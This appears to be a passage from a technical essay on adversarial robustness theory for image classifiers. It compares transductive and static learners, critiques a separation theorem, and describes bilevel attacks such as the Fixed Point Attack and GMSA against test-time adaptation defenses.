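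Rejectron's bound for the same d and n was 17% errors plus 17% rejections, but it held against an attacker who could submit any input. The learner here also has to know the perturbation set. If the attacker moves an input further than γ, the clean input may lie outside U<sup>−1</sup>(z), and h may label the clean and perturbed inputs differently.

Like Rejectron's guarantee, the bound holds for all possible batches at once, but it also covers all perturbations of the training inputs. Even an attacker who can predict the learner's response to every batch can't exceed the bound, so the learner needs no private randomness.

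### The relaxed robust shattering dimension

The VC dimension can make the bound much larger than necessary, because it counts labelings that no classifier meeting the two conditions could produce. Montasser and colleagues therefore introduced the relaxed robust shattering dimension, which can replace d in the realizable theorem. In the form the theorem uses, it is the largest k for which there are k clean inputs x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub> with this property. For every choice of labels y₁, …, y<sub>k</sub>, the attacker can turn each x<sub>i</sub> into some z<sub>i</sub> such that a single classifier in the class gives label y<sub>i</sub> to all of U<sup>−1</sup>(z<sub>i</sub>) for every i. The dimension is "relaxed" because the z<sub>i</sub> can depend on the labels. Each x<sub>i</sub> belongs to U<sup>−1</sup>(z<sub>i</sub>), so this dimension is never larger than the VC dimension.

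This dimension can be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, γ is 1, and the class contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite. To give k inputs alternating labels, a classifier needs a separate stretch of constant label around each one, at least 2 units long, or 1 unit if the input is at either end of the line. Five such stretches fit with gaps between them, but six would fill all 10 units and touch, so the dimension is 5. For n = 10,000, the bound is then about 0.8%, whereas the VC dimension gives no bound.

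### When no classifier is perfect

Let OPT<sub>r</sub> be the lowest error that any classifier in the class can reach against an attacker with radius r. In the agnostic version of the theorem, OPT<sub>2γ</sub> may be above zero, and usually no classifier meets both conditions for every input. The learner then measures how often a classifier violates each condition, on the training data and the test batch respectively, and returns the one whose larger violation rate is lowest. With high probability, its error on the attacked batch is at most

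$$2\,\mathrm{OPT}_{2\gamma} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the classifier can fail in two ways. It may misclassify a share OPT<sub>2γ</sub> of the clean test inputs. On another share of the same size, it may classify the clean input correctly but assign a different label somewhere in the inverse perturbation set, so the attacked input gets the wrong label. A second version of the bound uses the relaxed robust shattering dimension, but has a factor of 3.

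Like the realizable theorem, this one holds for all perturbations at once, including those of the training inputs, but it is weak for image classifiers. The best static model on RobustBench misclassifies at least 26% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If no network in the class could do better, the lowest achievable error at 16/255 would be at least as high, and the bound would allow the transductive learner more than 52% errors at 8/255. The bound would therefore not guarantee that the learner does as well as the static model, which doesn't use the batch.

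### Why the radius doubles

The attacker can move x by up to γ to reach z, and U<sup>−1</sup>(z) includes inputs up to γ away from z. The second condition can therefore apply to inputs up to 2γ away from x, even though the attacker cannot replace x with an input more than γ away.

Suppose γ = 1, half of all clean inputs are at 0 with label 0, and the other half are at 3 with label 1. The attacker can push inputs of the first class up to 1 and inputs of the second down to 2, so a threshold at 1.5 classifies every attacked input correctly, and OPT<sub>γ</sub> is 0. At radius 2γ, inputs from both classes could reach 1.5, where any classifier must get one class wrong, and OPT<sub>2γ</sub> is 50%. The realizable theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agnostic bound is at least 100%, which guarantees nothing.

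The agnostic learner fails in the following example. Suppose the class consists of all thresholds, the training inputs are clean, and the attacker moves every test input at 0 to 1 and every test input at 3 to 2. The inverse perturbation sets are then the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. The threshold at 1.5 cuts through both, so it violates the second condition on the entire batch. A classifier that labels every input 0 never violates that condition and gets only half of the training data wrong. The learner therefore selects this classifier or another threshold with the same score, all of which misclassify half the batch. A learner that ignored the batch could have chosen the threshold at 1.5 and made no mistakes.

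On a line, a static classifier can be perfectly robust whenever the gap between the classes is more than 2γ, but the transductive theorem requires a gap of more than 4γ. Montasser and colleagues note that for some hypothesis classes with VC dimension 1, OPT<sub>γ</sub> is 0% while OPT<sub>2γ</sub> is 100%.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, pixels range from 0 to 1 and the usual attack budget is 0.3. The doubled radius, 0.6, lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust at that radius for more than one digit.

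### Static learners have caught up

In 2021, accepting the doubled radius seemed reasonable because the known bounds for static learners were so poor. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, had proved that labeled data are enough to robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension d. But their bound was proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to d times the dual VC dimension d*. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of classifiers for which the inputs produce every possible pattern of answers, and it can be as high as 2<sup>d+1</sup> − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, which makes the bound useless with 10,000 examples. Familiar classes rarely reach this worst case, though, and for halfspaces d* equals d.

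The same paper showed that a static learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the class. In its example, the correct answer is always 1, and each classifier in the class answers 1 everywhere except at a few weak points close to some of the inputs. No two classifiers share a weak point. A static learner can pick a classifier with no weak points near the training inputs, but it has to choose before seeing the test inputs. A transductive learner also has the attacked test inputs, and if the inputs are far enough apart, it can pick a classifier with no weak points near any of them. A static learner can still succeed by going outside the class and taking a majority vote of any three classifiers, which is right everywhere because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

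The first of two steps forward since 2022 was to accept a slightly larger radius. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares a static learner with the best classifier at radius (1 + α)γ, where α = 1 gives the doubled radius of the transductive theorem. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data at the larger radius, then labels each input with that classifier's majority label in a small ball around that input. The number of examples needed grows only linearly with the VC dimension, but it also grows with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

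The second step removed both the larger radius and the dependence on the input dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) uses bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each model is a robust empirical risk minimizer, meaning it minimizes the number of training examples with an error anywhere in their perturbation sets. This is an idealized form of adversarial training. In the realizable case, the vote has a robust error of order d/n for any perturbation set, and the comparison uses the attacker's own radius γ.

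Bagging works because the attacker has to fool most of the models with a single perturbation. Each model may misclassify some perturbation of almost every input. But a model trained on an example classifies all perturbations of that example correctly, so any errors on them come from models whose resample left the example out. Montasser proved that for most inputs, no perturbation fools more than a small share of the models.

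| Learner | Benchmark radius | Error in the realizable case, up to constants and, in the 2019 and 2025 rows, logarithmic factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static, 2019 | γ | d · d*/n |
| Transductive, 2021 | 2γ | d · log(2n)/n |
| Static, 2025, inputs with p dimensions | (1 + α)γ | d · (log d + p · log(1 + 1/α))/n |
| Static, August 2026 | γ | d/n |

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave an independent proof with a similar method, in which each model trains on a random half of the data. They also removed the logarithmic factors from the agnostic bound for static learners. That bound is OPT<sub>γ</sub> plus a term that shrinks as the data grow, and it doesn't have the transductive theorem's factor of 2. Their rates match those of learning without an attacker, so static learners can't in general achieve better rates in terms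 of d and n.

The transductive theorem still has better constants. In the realizable case, the proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri bounds the static learner's average error by about 60d/n, or 6% for d = 10 and n = 10,000, compared with a bound of 1.5% for the transductive learner. The factor of 60 comes from a deliberately short proof and is probably much too large. The static bound also applies to classes 3γ apart, where the transductive learner can misclassify half the batch.

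The exponential gap of 2021 therefore came from weak proofs about static learners and is no longer evidence that learning from the batch helps. The transductive paper also left open whether a transductive learner can compete with OPT<sub>γ</sub>. The new results show that it can when the training data is clean, because it can ignore the batch and use the static learner's vote.

The transductive theorem still has two advantages. It allows perturbed training inputs, whereas the bagging theorems assume clean ones. It also needs only one classifier per batch. By contrast, Montasser proved that a learner that can access the class only through robust training may need to train at least d* models. With fewer, its robust error can stay above 20% with probability at least one third, however much data it has. Finding the single transductive classifier may still be hard, because the search must also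 determine the test inputs' labels.

### Fitting the test batch in practice

Montasser and colleagues suggested a practical version for neural networks. The developer runs adversarial training on the labeled data while also training the network to assign the same label to every point within the attack radius of each unlabeled test input. They ran no experiments.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested this idea as part of a defense that can also abstain. Their training objective has an extra term for the test batch. For each received input, PGD looks for a nearby point where the network departs from its own current answer, and training then pushes the network back toward that answer. This term had 15% of the total weight, after a warm-up period without it. The attacker simulated the training over ten rounds to prepare the batch. With abstention switched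 off, the results were:

| Robust accuracy | With the test-batch term | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, budget 0.3 | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 51.6% | 51.6% |

When every input had to be classified, fitting the test batch made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the result on MNIST by 3.5 points. With abstention allowed, it raised the result on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points and lowered it on MNIST by 0.8. Palumbo and colleagues suggested that robust predictions on MNIST are easy enough without the test inputs. That might explain why MNIST showed no gain, but not why the result fell.

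An ordinary adversarially trained network reached 44.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Training without the test-batch term did nearly seven points better, and that gain can't have come from learning from the test inputs. It may come partly from the attacker not having the final model and partly from the difference in attacks.

The theorem's conditions don't hold here, so these results don't contradict it. On MNIST, no classifier is robust at the doubled radius. On both datasets, the networks are also far too flexible for the bound to be informative. A small class has few classifiers that fit the training data and are still wrong on many clean test inputs, but a deep network can easily do both. If the network already misclassifies an attacked image, the extra term trains it to assign the same wrong label to everything nearby, including the original image.

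## Whether seeing the test batch makes robust learning easier

Static learners have closed the exponential gap of 2021, but transductive learners could still have a smaller advantage. Chen and colleagues argued for an advantage in their 2021 preprint *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*. Their first argument, from the order of moves, is correct but implies very little about what a defender can do. They then claimed to prove that every static learner fails on a certain task where a transductive learner succeeds, but this theorem is false for the attacker that the preprint defines.

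### What moving last is worth

Write L(F, V′) for the share of errors that a classifier F makes on the attacked batch V′. The max-min inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'} \min_F L(F, V')\Big] \;\le\; \min_F \mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'} L(F, V')\Big].$$

On the right, the defender picks a static model and the attacker responds to it. On the left, the attacker goes first and the defender picks a model for that particular batch. The left side can't be larger, because a defender who picks second can still choose the model they would have picked first. Chen and colleagues added that the left side is zero if the class of classifiers is rich enough, and called this first evidence that the transductive problem is strictly easier.

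The minimum on the left depends on the correct labels, which V′ includes and the defender never receives. Suppose every label is a coin toss independent of the input, and the attacker does nothing. No learner can get below 50% error on average. But for any batch of distinct inputs, a rich class contains a classifier that matches all the tosses, so the left side is zero. The minimum measures whether a good model exists, and for a large neural network one nearly always does. Chen and colleagues recognized this limit, writing that the value of the game gives no insight into whether a good defense algorithm exists, since an algorithm has only unlabeled inputs.

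Even the zero requires more than the infinite VC dimension that the preprint assumes. The class must be able to give the actual batch any labels, and the attacker must be unable to turn two images in the batch with different labels, such as a horse and a truck, into the same picture.

A fair comparison minimizes over adaptation rules, which see the training data D and the unlabeled batch U′ but not the labels:

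$$\min_\Gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{D,V}\Big[\max_{V'} L\big(\Gamma(D, U'), V'\big)\Big].$$

The defender again commits first, as in the game described earlier. A static model is a transductive defense that ignores U′, so the best transductive defense is at least as good as the best static model against the same attacker.

This doesn't show how well any particular transductive defense performs. For example, the learner of Montasser and colleagues can get half the batch wrong on a task where a fixed threshold makes no mistakes. A rule must get useful information from U′ to do strictly better than static models.

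### Turning a transductive learner into a static one

Without an attacker, there isn't much to get. Montasser and colleagues describe the standard argument, which builds a static learner out of a transductive one. Suppose the transductive learner takes 5,000 labeled examples and 5,000 test inputs. A static learner with 10,000 labeled examples can use it to classify a new input x:

1. Choose 5,000 of the examples at random and keep their labels.
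2. Take 4,999 of the remaining examples and hide their labels.
3. Put x in a random position among them, which makes a batch of 5,000.
4. Run the transductive learner on this batch and return the label it gives to x.

The new input comes from the same distribution as the other 4,999, so nothing distinguishes it from them. The chance of an error on x therefore equals the transductive learner's average error on a batch. If that is 2%, the static learner's error is also 2%, with only twice as many labeled examples. Conversely, any static model can be run on a batch. The argument assumes that the batch comes from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover the zip code in which one person wrote all the digits.

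With an attacker, the construction fails at step 2. The transductive learner's guarantee applies to a batch that the attacker has altered as a whole, but the static learner has only clean examples to put around x. It could try to alter them itself, but it doesn't have the attacker's method, and the attacker may choose all the perturbations in a batch together.

The static learner could also leave the other examples clean, which the attacker's rules usually permit, but then the attacker knows which input will be scored. Suppose the guarantee allows errors on 1.5% of a 5,000-input batch, or 75 inputs. A transductive learner that always misclassifies a lone altered input makes one error, or 0.02%, and meets the guarantee, but the static learner built from it is wrong on every attacked input.

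In the real batch game, the attacker has to do damage across the whole batch, and the defender can compare the altered inputs, as in the earlier majority vote over three readings. But a batch full of altered inputs may mislead a learner that copes well with one, so neither game is always harder than the other.

So the usual proof that the two settings are equivalent fails, but that doesn't prove they differ. In 2023, Montasser still wrote that transductive learners might have an inherent advantage. The 2026 bagging results limit how large that advantage can be, because they bring a static learner's error in the realizable case down to the order of d/n. The four-step construction shows that a transductive learner with a batch as large as its training set can't beat that order in the worst case, even when nobody attacks. Seeing the batch can therefore reduce the error on the hardest tasks by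 at most a constant factor, though it could still help a great deal on particular tasks.

The settings do differ in that a static learner sometimes has to return a classifier from outside the class to be robust, while Montasser and colleagues point out that a transductive learner never gains much by using labels that no classifier in the class would give. Suppose the learner mislabels 2% of the attacked batch, and some classifier in the class labels the whole batch correctly. The learner can replace its labels with the closest ones that any classifier in the class would give. These differ from the original labels on at most 2% of the inputs, so at most 4% are wrong.

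### Batches of one

If the transductive learner works on a single test input, the static learner doesn't need other examples to fill the batch, and the construction still works under attack. Let h(x) be the label that the adaptation rule gives when the batch contains only x. Then h is a static classifier, though it may be very slow. An attacker who knows the training data and the rule has the same options against h as against the transductive defense, so the two have the same robust error.

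A deterministic defense that adapts to each input separately and keeps no state between inputs is itself a static model, so it can't be more robust than every static model. If the defense uses private randomness, the equivalent static model has to draw new random numbers for each answer, and any advantage over deterministic static models comes from that randomness.

### The separation theorem

The theorem of Chen and colleagues is about a batch of one. It uses a task from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, where each input is a list of d numbers (d now stands for the number of coordinates, not the VC dimension). A coin toss decides whether the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

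$$x = y\mu + \sigma\zeta,$$

where ζ is standard Gaussian noise. The vector μ is the center of class +1, and −μ is the center of class −1. The learner has to estimate μ from n labeled examples. The attacker can change every coordinate of a test input by up to ε.

Schmidt and colleagues showed that, without an attacker, one labeled example is enough to reach 1% error on this task if μ has length √d and σ is at most about d<sup>1/4</sup>. The robust version needs many more examples, on the order of ε²√d up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer, every static learner's expected error under attack is close to 50%, however much computing power it has. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks, where an adversarially trained network classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

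The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends on the data. In a second task, the clean inputs contain only the values +1 and −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a static learner, which doesn't need to see the test batch.

Chen and colleagues took the Gaussian task with a number of examples that is enough for clean inputs but too small for static robustness. For a small number ν of the user's choice, with large enough d and a suitable σ, they claimed two things:

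- Every static learner has an expected error under attack of at least (1 − ν)/2.
- Some transductive learner that receives one attacked test input has an expected error of at most ν.

For ν = 0.1, this would be a gap between 45% and 10%. But the two claims can't both be true. The transductive learner in the proof is deterministic and works on one input, so the h defined above is a static classifier with the same error. If that error is at most 10%, the claim about static learners is false. But the claim about static learners follows from the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, so the transductive claim is the doubtful one.

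### An attack that removes the label

A direct calculation confirms that the transductive claim is false. The calculation isn't from a published paper, but it uses the same attack that Schmidt and colleagues used against static learners. Their perturbation depends on the training data and the label, not on the classifier, so an attacker can prepare it before any final model exists.

Draw each coordinate of μ from a standard Gaussian. After seeing the training data D, the best estimate of μ is its posterior mean

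$$m(D) = \frac{1}{n + \sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The true center is μ = m(D) + w. The remaining error w is Gaussian with mean zero and doesn't depend on D. The attacker knows D and the label of the test input, and submits

$$x' = x - y\,m(D) = y w + \sigma\zeta.$$

Given D, the vectors w and −w are equally likely, so the attacked input x′ has the same distribution whether y is +1 or −1. The defender has only D, x′ and perhaps some private random numbers. None of these contain any information about the label, so every adaptation rule is wrong half the time.

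The perturbation must also stay within the budget of ε per coordinate. Each coordinate of m(D) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance n/(n + σ²). Chen and colleagues require n ≤ ε²σ²/(16 log d), so the standard deviation of each coordinate is at most ε/(4√log d). The probability that at least one of the d coordinates exceeds ε in absolute value is then at most 2/d<sup>7</sup>. Averaged over μ, the error of any transductive learner is therefore at least 1/2 − 1/d<sup>7</sup>, so it is at least that high for some μ.

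The argument against the theorem still holds when μ has length exactly √d, as the theorem requires, rather than approximately √d, as a Gaussian μ does. If μ is uniform on the sphere of radius √d, an attacker who knows μ can subtract y times the component of μ along m(D). Given the data and the size of that component, the rest of μ is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, so x′ again contains no information about the label. The perturbation is about the same size as before.

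A larger batch doesn't help against this attack either. If the attacker subtracts y·m(D) from every input, using each input's own label, the batch consists of vectors of the form

$$x'_j = y_j w + \sigma\zeta_j.$$

Reversing all the labels and replacing w with −w gives a second explanation of the same batch that is as likely as the first. Any answer that gets k of N inputs right under one explanation gets N − k right under the other, so the expected error is 50%. With enough inputs, the defender can sort the batch into its two classes almost perfectly, but it can't tell which class is which, so it gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, with equal probability.

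Some round numbers show how small the perturbation is. Take 100 million coordinates, ten training examples, noise with a standard deviation of 100 per coordinate and a budget of 0.5. The coordinates of μ are typically around 1. The largest coordinate of m(D) is about 0.18, well within the budget. A simple static rule averages the ten vectors y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and answers +1 if the test input points in roughly the same direction as the average. Its error depends heavily on what the attacker knows:

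| What the attacker does | Error of the averaging rule |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.08% |
| Moves every coordinate by 0.5 against the true class center, without having seen D | 2.9% |
| Subtracts y·m(D) | 50% |
| Subtracts 2y·m(D) | 99.9% |

Someone who knows only D cannot distinguish an input with the doubled perturbation from a clean input of the other class. Any learner that is usually right on clean inputs is therefore wrong equally often on these perturbed inputs. A defender who expected the doubled perturbation could reverse the learner's answers, but no defender can do well against the single perturbation.

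### Where the proof goes wrong

The transductive learner in the proof splits its training data in two. It uses one part to train a classifier and holds back the other for a check:

1. Train a linear classifier on the first part.
2. When x′ arrives, tilt this classifier toward x′ until it labels x′ as +1 with a large margin. Tilt it the other way to get a second candidate that labels x′ as −1.
3. Count how many of the held-back examples each candidate gets wrong or classifies with too small a margin.
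4. Give x′ the label from the candidate with the lower count.

The idea is sensible because the two candidates differ only by a multiple of x′, so the count shows whether x′ points toward the held-back examples of class +1 or away from them. The learner needs only one correct label and doesn't have to estimate μ well everywhere. Chen and colleagues saw this as the reason the learner could manage with less data than a static one.

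The proof first shows that the correct candidate would have the lower count on average over new examples. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to stray from its expected value, to conclude that the correct candidate will almost certainly have the lower count on the held-back examples too. This step is invalid because the inequality applies only to quantities fixed without looking at those examples. The candidates depend on x′, which comes from an attacker who, by the preprint's definition, has seen all of D, including the held-back part.

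In the numerical example, the inner product between the average training vector and an unattacked test input of class +1 is about 100 million, with random variation of about a third of that. Subtracting m(D) brings the expected inner product down to zero. About 99.9% of this reduction comes from the noise in the ten training examples, which m(D) also contains, and the rest comes from the overlap between m(D) and the true center μ. An attacker who hasn't seen the examples can't match their noise, and using Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes that the attacker hasn't seen them.

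To repair the step, one would have to prove that the held-back examples give the right verdict for every x′ the attacker could submit. This is impossible because the attack leaves the defender no information to check against.

The later conference paper by Chen and colleagues, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, omits the theorem without explanation. There seems to be no published correction, and no later theorem establishing a separation against an attacker who knows the training data.

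### Attackers who haven't seen the training data

If the attacker knows nothing about the held-back examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies and the rest of the proof appears to hold, so the transductive learner has a small error. But so does the static classifier h, which has the same error against any attacker. Even the averaging rule in the table gets only 2.9% of the inputs wrong when the attacker knows μ exactly but hasn't seen D. The lower bound for static learners depends on an attacker who has seen the training data. The gap between 45% and 10% therefore comes from comparing a static learner whose training data the attacker knows with a transductive learner whose data are partly secret. It shows the value of keeping training data secret, which a static learner can do too.

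A test batch can help a defender who has a secret of this kind. Suppose that, in the numerical example, the defender has one extra labeled example that the attacker hasn't seen, and the attacker subtracts y·m(D) from every test input. A static model can compare each test input with the secret example, but the noise is as large as the signal, so the model misclassifies about 16% of the inputs. A transductive defender with a batch of 100 can first sort the inputs into two groups and then compare the secret example with each group as a whole. Most of the noise averages out, so the defender makes almost no mistakes.

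The defender needs both the batch and the secret example to achieve this result. Without the secret example, its error is 50%, however large the batch is. This calculation covers only one attack, though, and an attacker who expected the defender to sort the batch might choose perturbations that make the groups harder to find.

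## How an attacker plans against a model that has not been trained yet

In the Gaussian task, a simple formula gave the attacker a batch that no defender could classify. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so the attacker has to search for a harmful batch, and the model it must fool doesn't exist during the search. Chen and colleagues described this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another:

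$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} L_a(F^*, V') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^* \in \arg\min_F L_d(F, D, U').$$

In the inner problem, the defender's adaptation rule trains the final model F* on the training data D and the received batch U′ by minimizing the loss L_d. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to make F* err on that same batch. The defender would prefer to minimize the attacker's gain L_a directly, but can't calculate it without the labels. The attacker therefore looks for batches on which the defender can reach a low L_d and still make many errors.

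### Why ordinary gradients aren't enough

When the target is a static model, PGD only has to measure how a small change to an image changes the loss. Here a change to the batch has two effects:

$$\frac{dL_a}{dU'} = \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial U'} + \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial F^*}\,\frac{dF^*}{dU'}.$$

The first term treats the model as fixed and is easy to compute. The second accounts for the change in the model that the defender will train.

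Chen and colleagues named three difficulties. One is that the attacker can't usefully differentiate through the defender's training. One defense they attacked trains a new network for every batch, with 100 passes over 50,000 images in groups of 64. To get the second term, the attacker would have to trace each pixel's effect through about 78,000 updates. Croce and colleagues warn that gradients can vanish or explode over many iterations. Chen and colleagues also considered replacing the training with a differentiable formula from neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates how large networks learn, but no existing version covered training on unlabeled test inputs.

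Another difficulty is that the model trains on the attacker's batch, so changing the batch also changes the model the attacker has to fool. It's easy to find a batch that fools a model trained on some other batch, but the attacker needs one that fools the model trained on that same batch.

Finally, private randomness can make the result of the training random, so defeating one simulated model isn't enough.

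Short updates are much easier for an attacker to handle. Many methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model to a new kind of data, take only one gradient step per batch, and an attacker can differentiate through a single step. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on such methods that spoil the answers to other people's inputs. In most of their experiments, they only recomputed the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. They ignored the gradient step because it is short and because including it can make the gradients inconsistent and require a lot of computation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes replacing the adapted parameters with the current ones, or with those of a surrogate model, as a common approximation.

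Treating part of the defender's response as fixed can work against longer procedures too. One defense corrects a network's internal signals in several steps, and its developers argued that its gradients were too hard to calculate for an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues treated the final corrections as constants and ran 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% when they attacked the underlying network and used the resulting images against the defense. But if the defender trains a network from scratch, the old parameters may predict the new ones poorly, and the attacker has to simulate the training.

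### The Fixed Point Attack

Chen and colleagues had already presented two attacks of this kind in the 2021 preprint that contains the false separation theorem. They adapted the simpler one, the Fixed Point Attack, from earlier work on bilevel problems in supervised learning:

1. Start with the base model.
2. Run PGD against the latest model to alter every input in the clean batch.
3. Run the adaptation rule on the altered batch, as the defender would, to get the next model.
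4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Submit the batch that caused the most errors on the model trained on it.

With one round, this is an ordinary transfer attack from the base model. With more rounds, the attacker hopes to reach a fixed point, which is a batch that PGD would leave unchanged after the defender has trained on it.

The attack was weak in experiments. Each round finds a batch that fools the latest model, but the defender will use the next model. Step 2 does not account for this change, so the attack may never converge.

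### The Greedy Model Space Attack

The stronger attack relies on transfer between models, as in the earlier experiment with two independently trained networks. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a good batch should also fool the models that the defender would have trained on slightly different batches. They therefore gave the attacker a new objective:

$$\max_{U'} \; \min_{\bar{U} \in \mathcal{N}(U')} L_a\big(\Gamma(\bar{U}),\, U'\big).$$

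Here 𝒩(U′) contains batches close to U′, and Γ(Ū) is the model that the adaptation rule produces from one such batch, Ū. The set of these models is called a model space. The batch that the attacker submits no longer has to be the one that trained the model. The attacker can train several models, hold them fixed and use PGD to look for a batch that fools them all.

This objective is more demanding than the original. If U′ counts as one of its own neighbors, it can't score higher here than it does against the model trained on it. A high score therefore guarantees success in the original problem, at least when the rule has no randomness, but a low score doesn't rule out success.

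The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) is a crude way to pursue the new objective. It doesn't explore the neighborhood of a batch and simply uses every model from the earlier rounds. In round i, the attacker has the base model F<sup>(0)</sup> and the simulated models F<sup>(1)</sup> to F<sup>(i)</sup>, and alters the clean batch to maximize one of two scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{AVG}} = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L_a(F^{(j)}, V'), \qquad L_{\mathrm{MIN}} = \min_{0 \le j \le i} L_a(F^{(j)}, V').$$

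The attacker then runs the adaptation rule on the new batch and adds the resulting model to the collection. After the last round, the attacker chooses a batch the same way as in the Fixed Point Attack.

GMSA-AVG maximizes the average loss, and GMSA-MIN maximizes the loss on whichever model is hardest to fool. Suppose there are three simulated models for a two-class task, and a model makes an error when its loss is above 0.7. One perturbation causes losses of 5, 5 and 0.1, which average 3.4, but it fools only two of the models. Another causes a loss of 1 on each model and fools all three. GMSA-AVG would choose the first perturbation, and GMSA-MIN would choose the second. However, a single model that resists every perturbation keeps the minimum low, which can prevent GMSA-MIN from making progress against the others.

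Attacking several models also helps when the defender uses private randomness, because the average loss across those models roughly estimates the expected loss over the defender's possible random draws.

An attacker who relies on transfer should keep a perturbation that raises the loss even when it doesn't fool the simulated model, since it may still fool the real one. AutoAttack discards such perturbations by default and returns the original image. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's images to one adaptive defense, the defense's accuracy was 60.9%. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when they instead used a version of PGD that kept the highest-loss perturbations.

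### An example with a shared weakness

Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph in two ways, by amounts δ₁ and δ₂ between −1 and 1. The defender has two models and chooses between them after receiving the altered photograph:

- Model A errs if δ₁ ≥ 0.4 or δ₂ ≥ 0.8.
- Model B errs if δ₁ ≤ −0.4 or δ₂ ≥ 0.8.
- The defender uses B when δ₁ is positive and A otherwise.

The attacker, who knows all of this, begins the Fixed Point Attack with model A and the unaltered photograph. The smallest change that fools A is in δ₁, so PGD raises δ₁ to 1. The defender responds with B, which classifies the photograph correctly. The attacker then targets B by lowering δ₁ to −1, and the defender goes back to A. The attack can cycle like this forever without causing an error.

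Differentiating through the defender's choice wouldn't help the attacker. The choice stays the same when δ₁ moves from 0.6 to 0.7, so its derivative there is zero. At δ₁ = 0, the choice jumps from one model to the other.

GMSA also starts by raising δ₁ to 1, but it keeps model A in the collection when B appears. It then compares perturbations by their effect on both models:

| δ₁, δ₂ | Share of the two models that err | Worst case for the attacker | Model the defender uses | Result |
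| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 50% | One model is right | B | Correct |
| −1, 0 | 50% | One model is right | A | Correct |
| 0, 1 | 100% | Both models err | A | Error |

Both versions of GMSA prefer δ₂ = 1, which fools the defender whichever model it uses.

Without the δ₂ weakness, A errs only when δ₁ ≥ 0.4 and B only when δ₁ ≤ −0.4. Every attack then fails, because B is right whenever δ₁ is positive and A is right otherwise. GMSA can find perturbations that fool half of its simulated models, but the defender never uses the models that a given perturbation fools. As in the earlier game with two perturbations, the defender wins because it sees the perturbation before choosing a model, and it doesn't need to keep anything secret. Since there is only one photograph, a static model that applied the same rule would be just as robust.

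Anticipating the defender therefore works best when the models that the rule can produce share weaknesses. An attack can also succeed without a shared weakness if the rule has a flaw. Suppose the defender mistakenly uses A when δ₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Setting δ₁ to 0.45 then causes an error, although the same perturbation wouldn't fool B. The Fixed Point Attack would probably push δ₁ to 1 and miss this error, and GMSA would not favor 0.45 over any other value that fools one of the two models. Chen and colleagues accept that such "brittle" attacks may exist but expect them to be hard to find.

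### What the attacker needs

In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds, so the attacker ran the adaptation ten times for each batch, while the defender ran it once. PGD also takes more computation in GMSA, which uses a gradient from every model in the collection at every step. With 100 steps per round, the Fixed Point Attack computes 1,000 gradients for each image over ten rounds, while GMSA-AVG computes 5,500. GMSA-MIN needed more steps to make progress, so Chen and colleagues multiplied the steps per round by the number of models, which brings the total to 38,500.

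Croce and colleagues suggest that slow adaptation could become an advantage for a defender if it makes attacks take more computation. Needing ten times as much training probably won't stop a well-funded attacker, but a deadline might, because the attacker can't start planning until the clean batch is available and has to finish before the defender collects the inputs.

The attacker also needs all the information available in the one-round game, including the training data. An attacker without it could run the simulations on similar data, but the simulated models might then have different weaknesses from the real one. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defense for test-time adaptation, likewise assumes an attacker who knows the model, the rule, the batch and its labels, and describes this as a worst-case analysis.

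Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider such assumptions unrealistic for a cloud service, because an outsider normally can't see the updated parameters or other users' inputs. Trying many versions of an image is also difficult, because each query can change the model. Their attacker starts with a public copy of the initial model and trains it to match the service's class probabilities on the attacker's own inputs. Attacks planned on this copy worked about as well as those planned with the real parameters. Because the attacker can't see other users' images, they plan with their own and keep the altered versions statistically similar to ordinary images.

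These experiments give a defender less reason to rely on hiding the model's current parameters. However, the attacker still had the initial model and was trying to spoil the answers to other users' inputs. The experiments don't show how well GMSA would work with equally limited knowledge.

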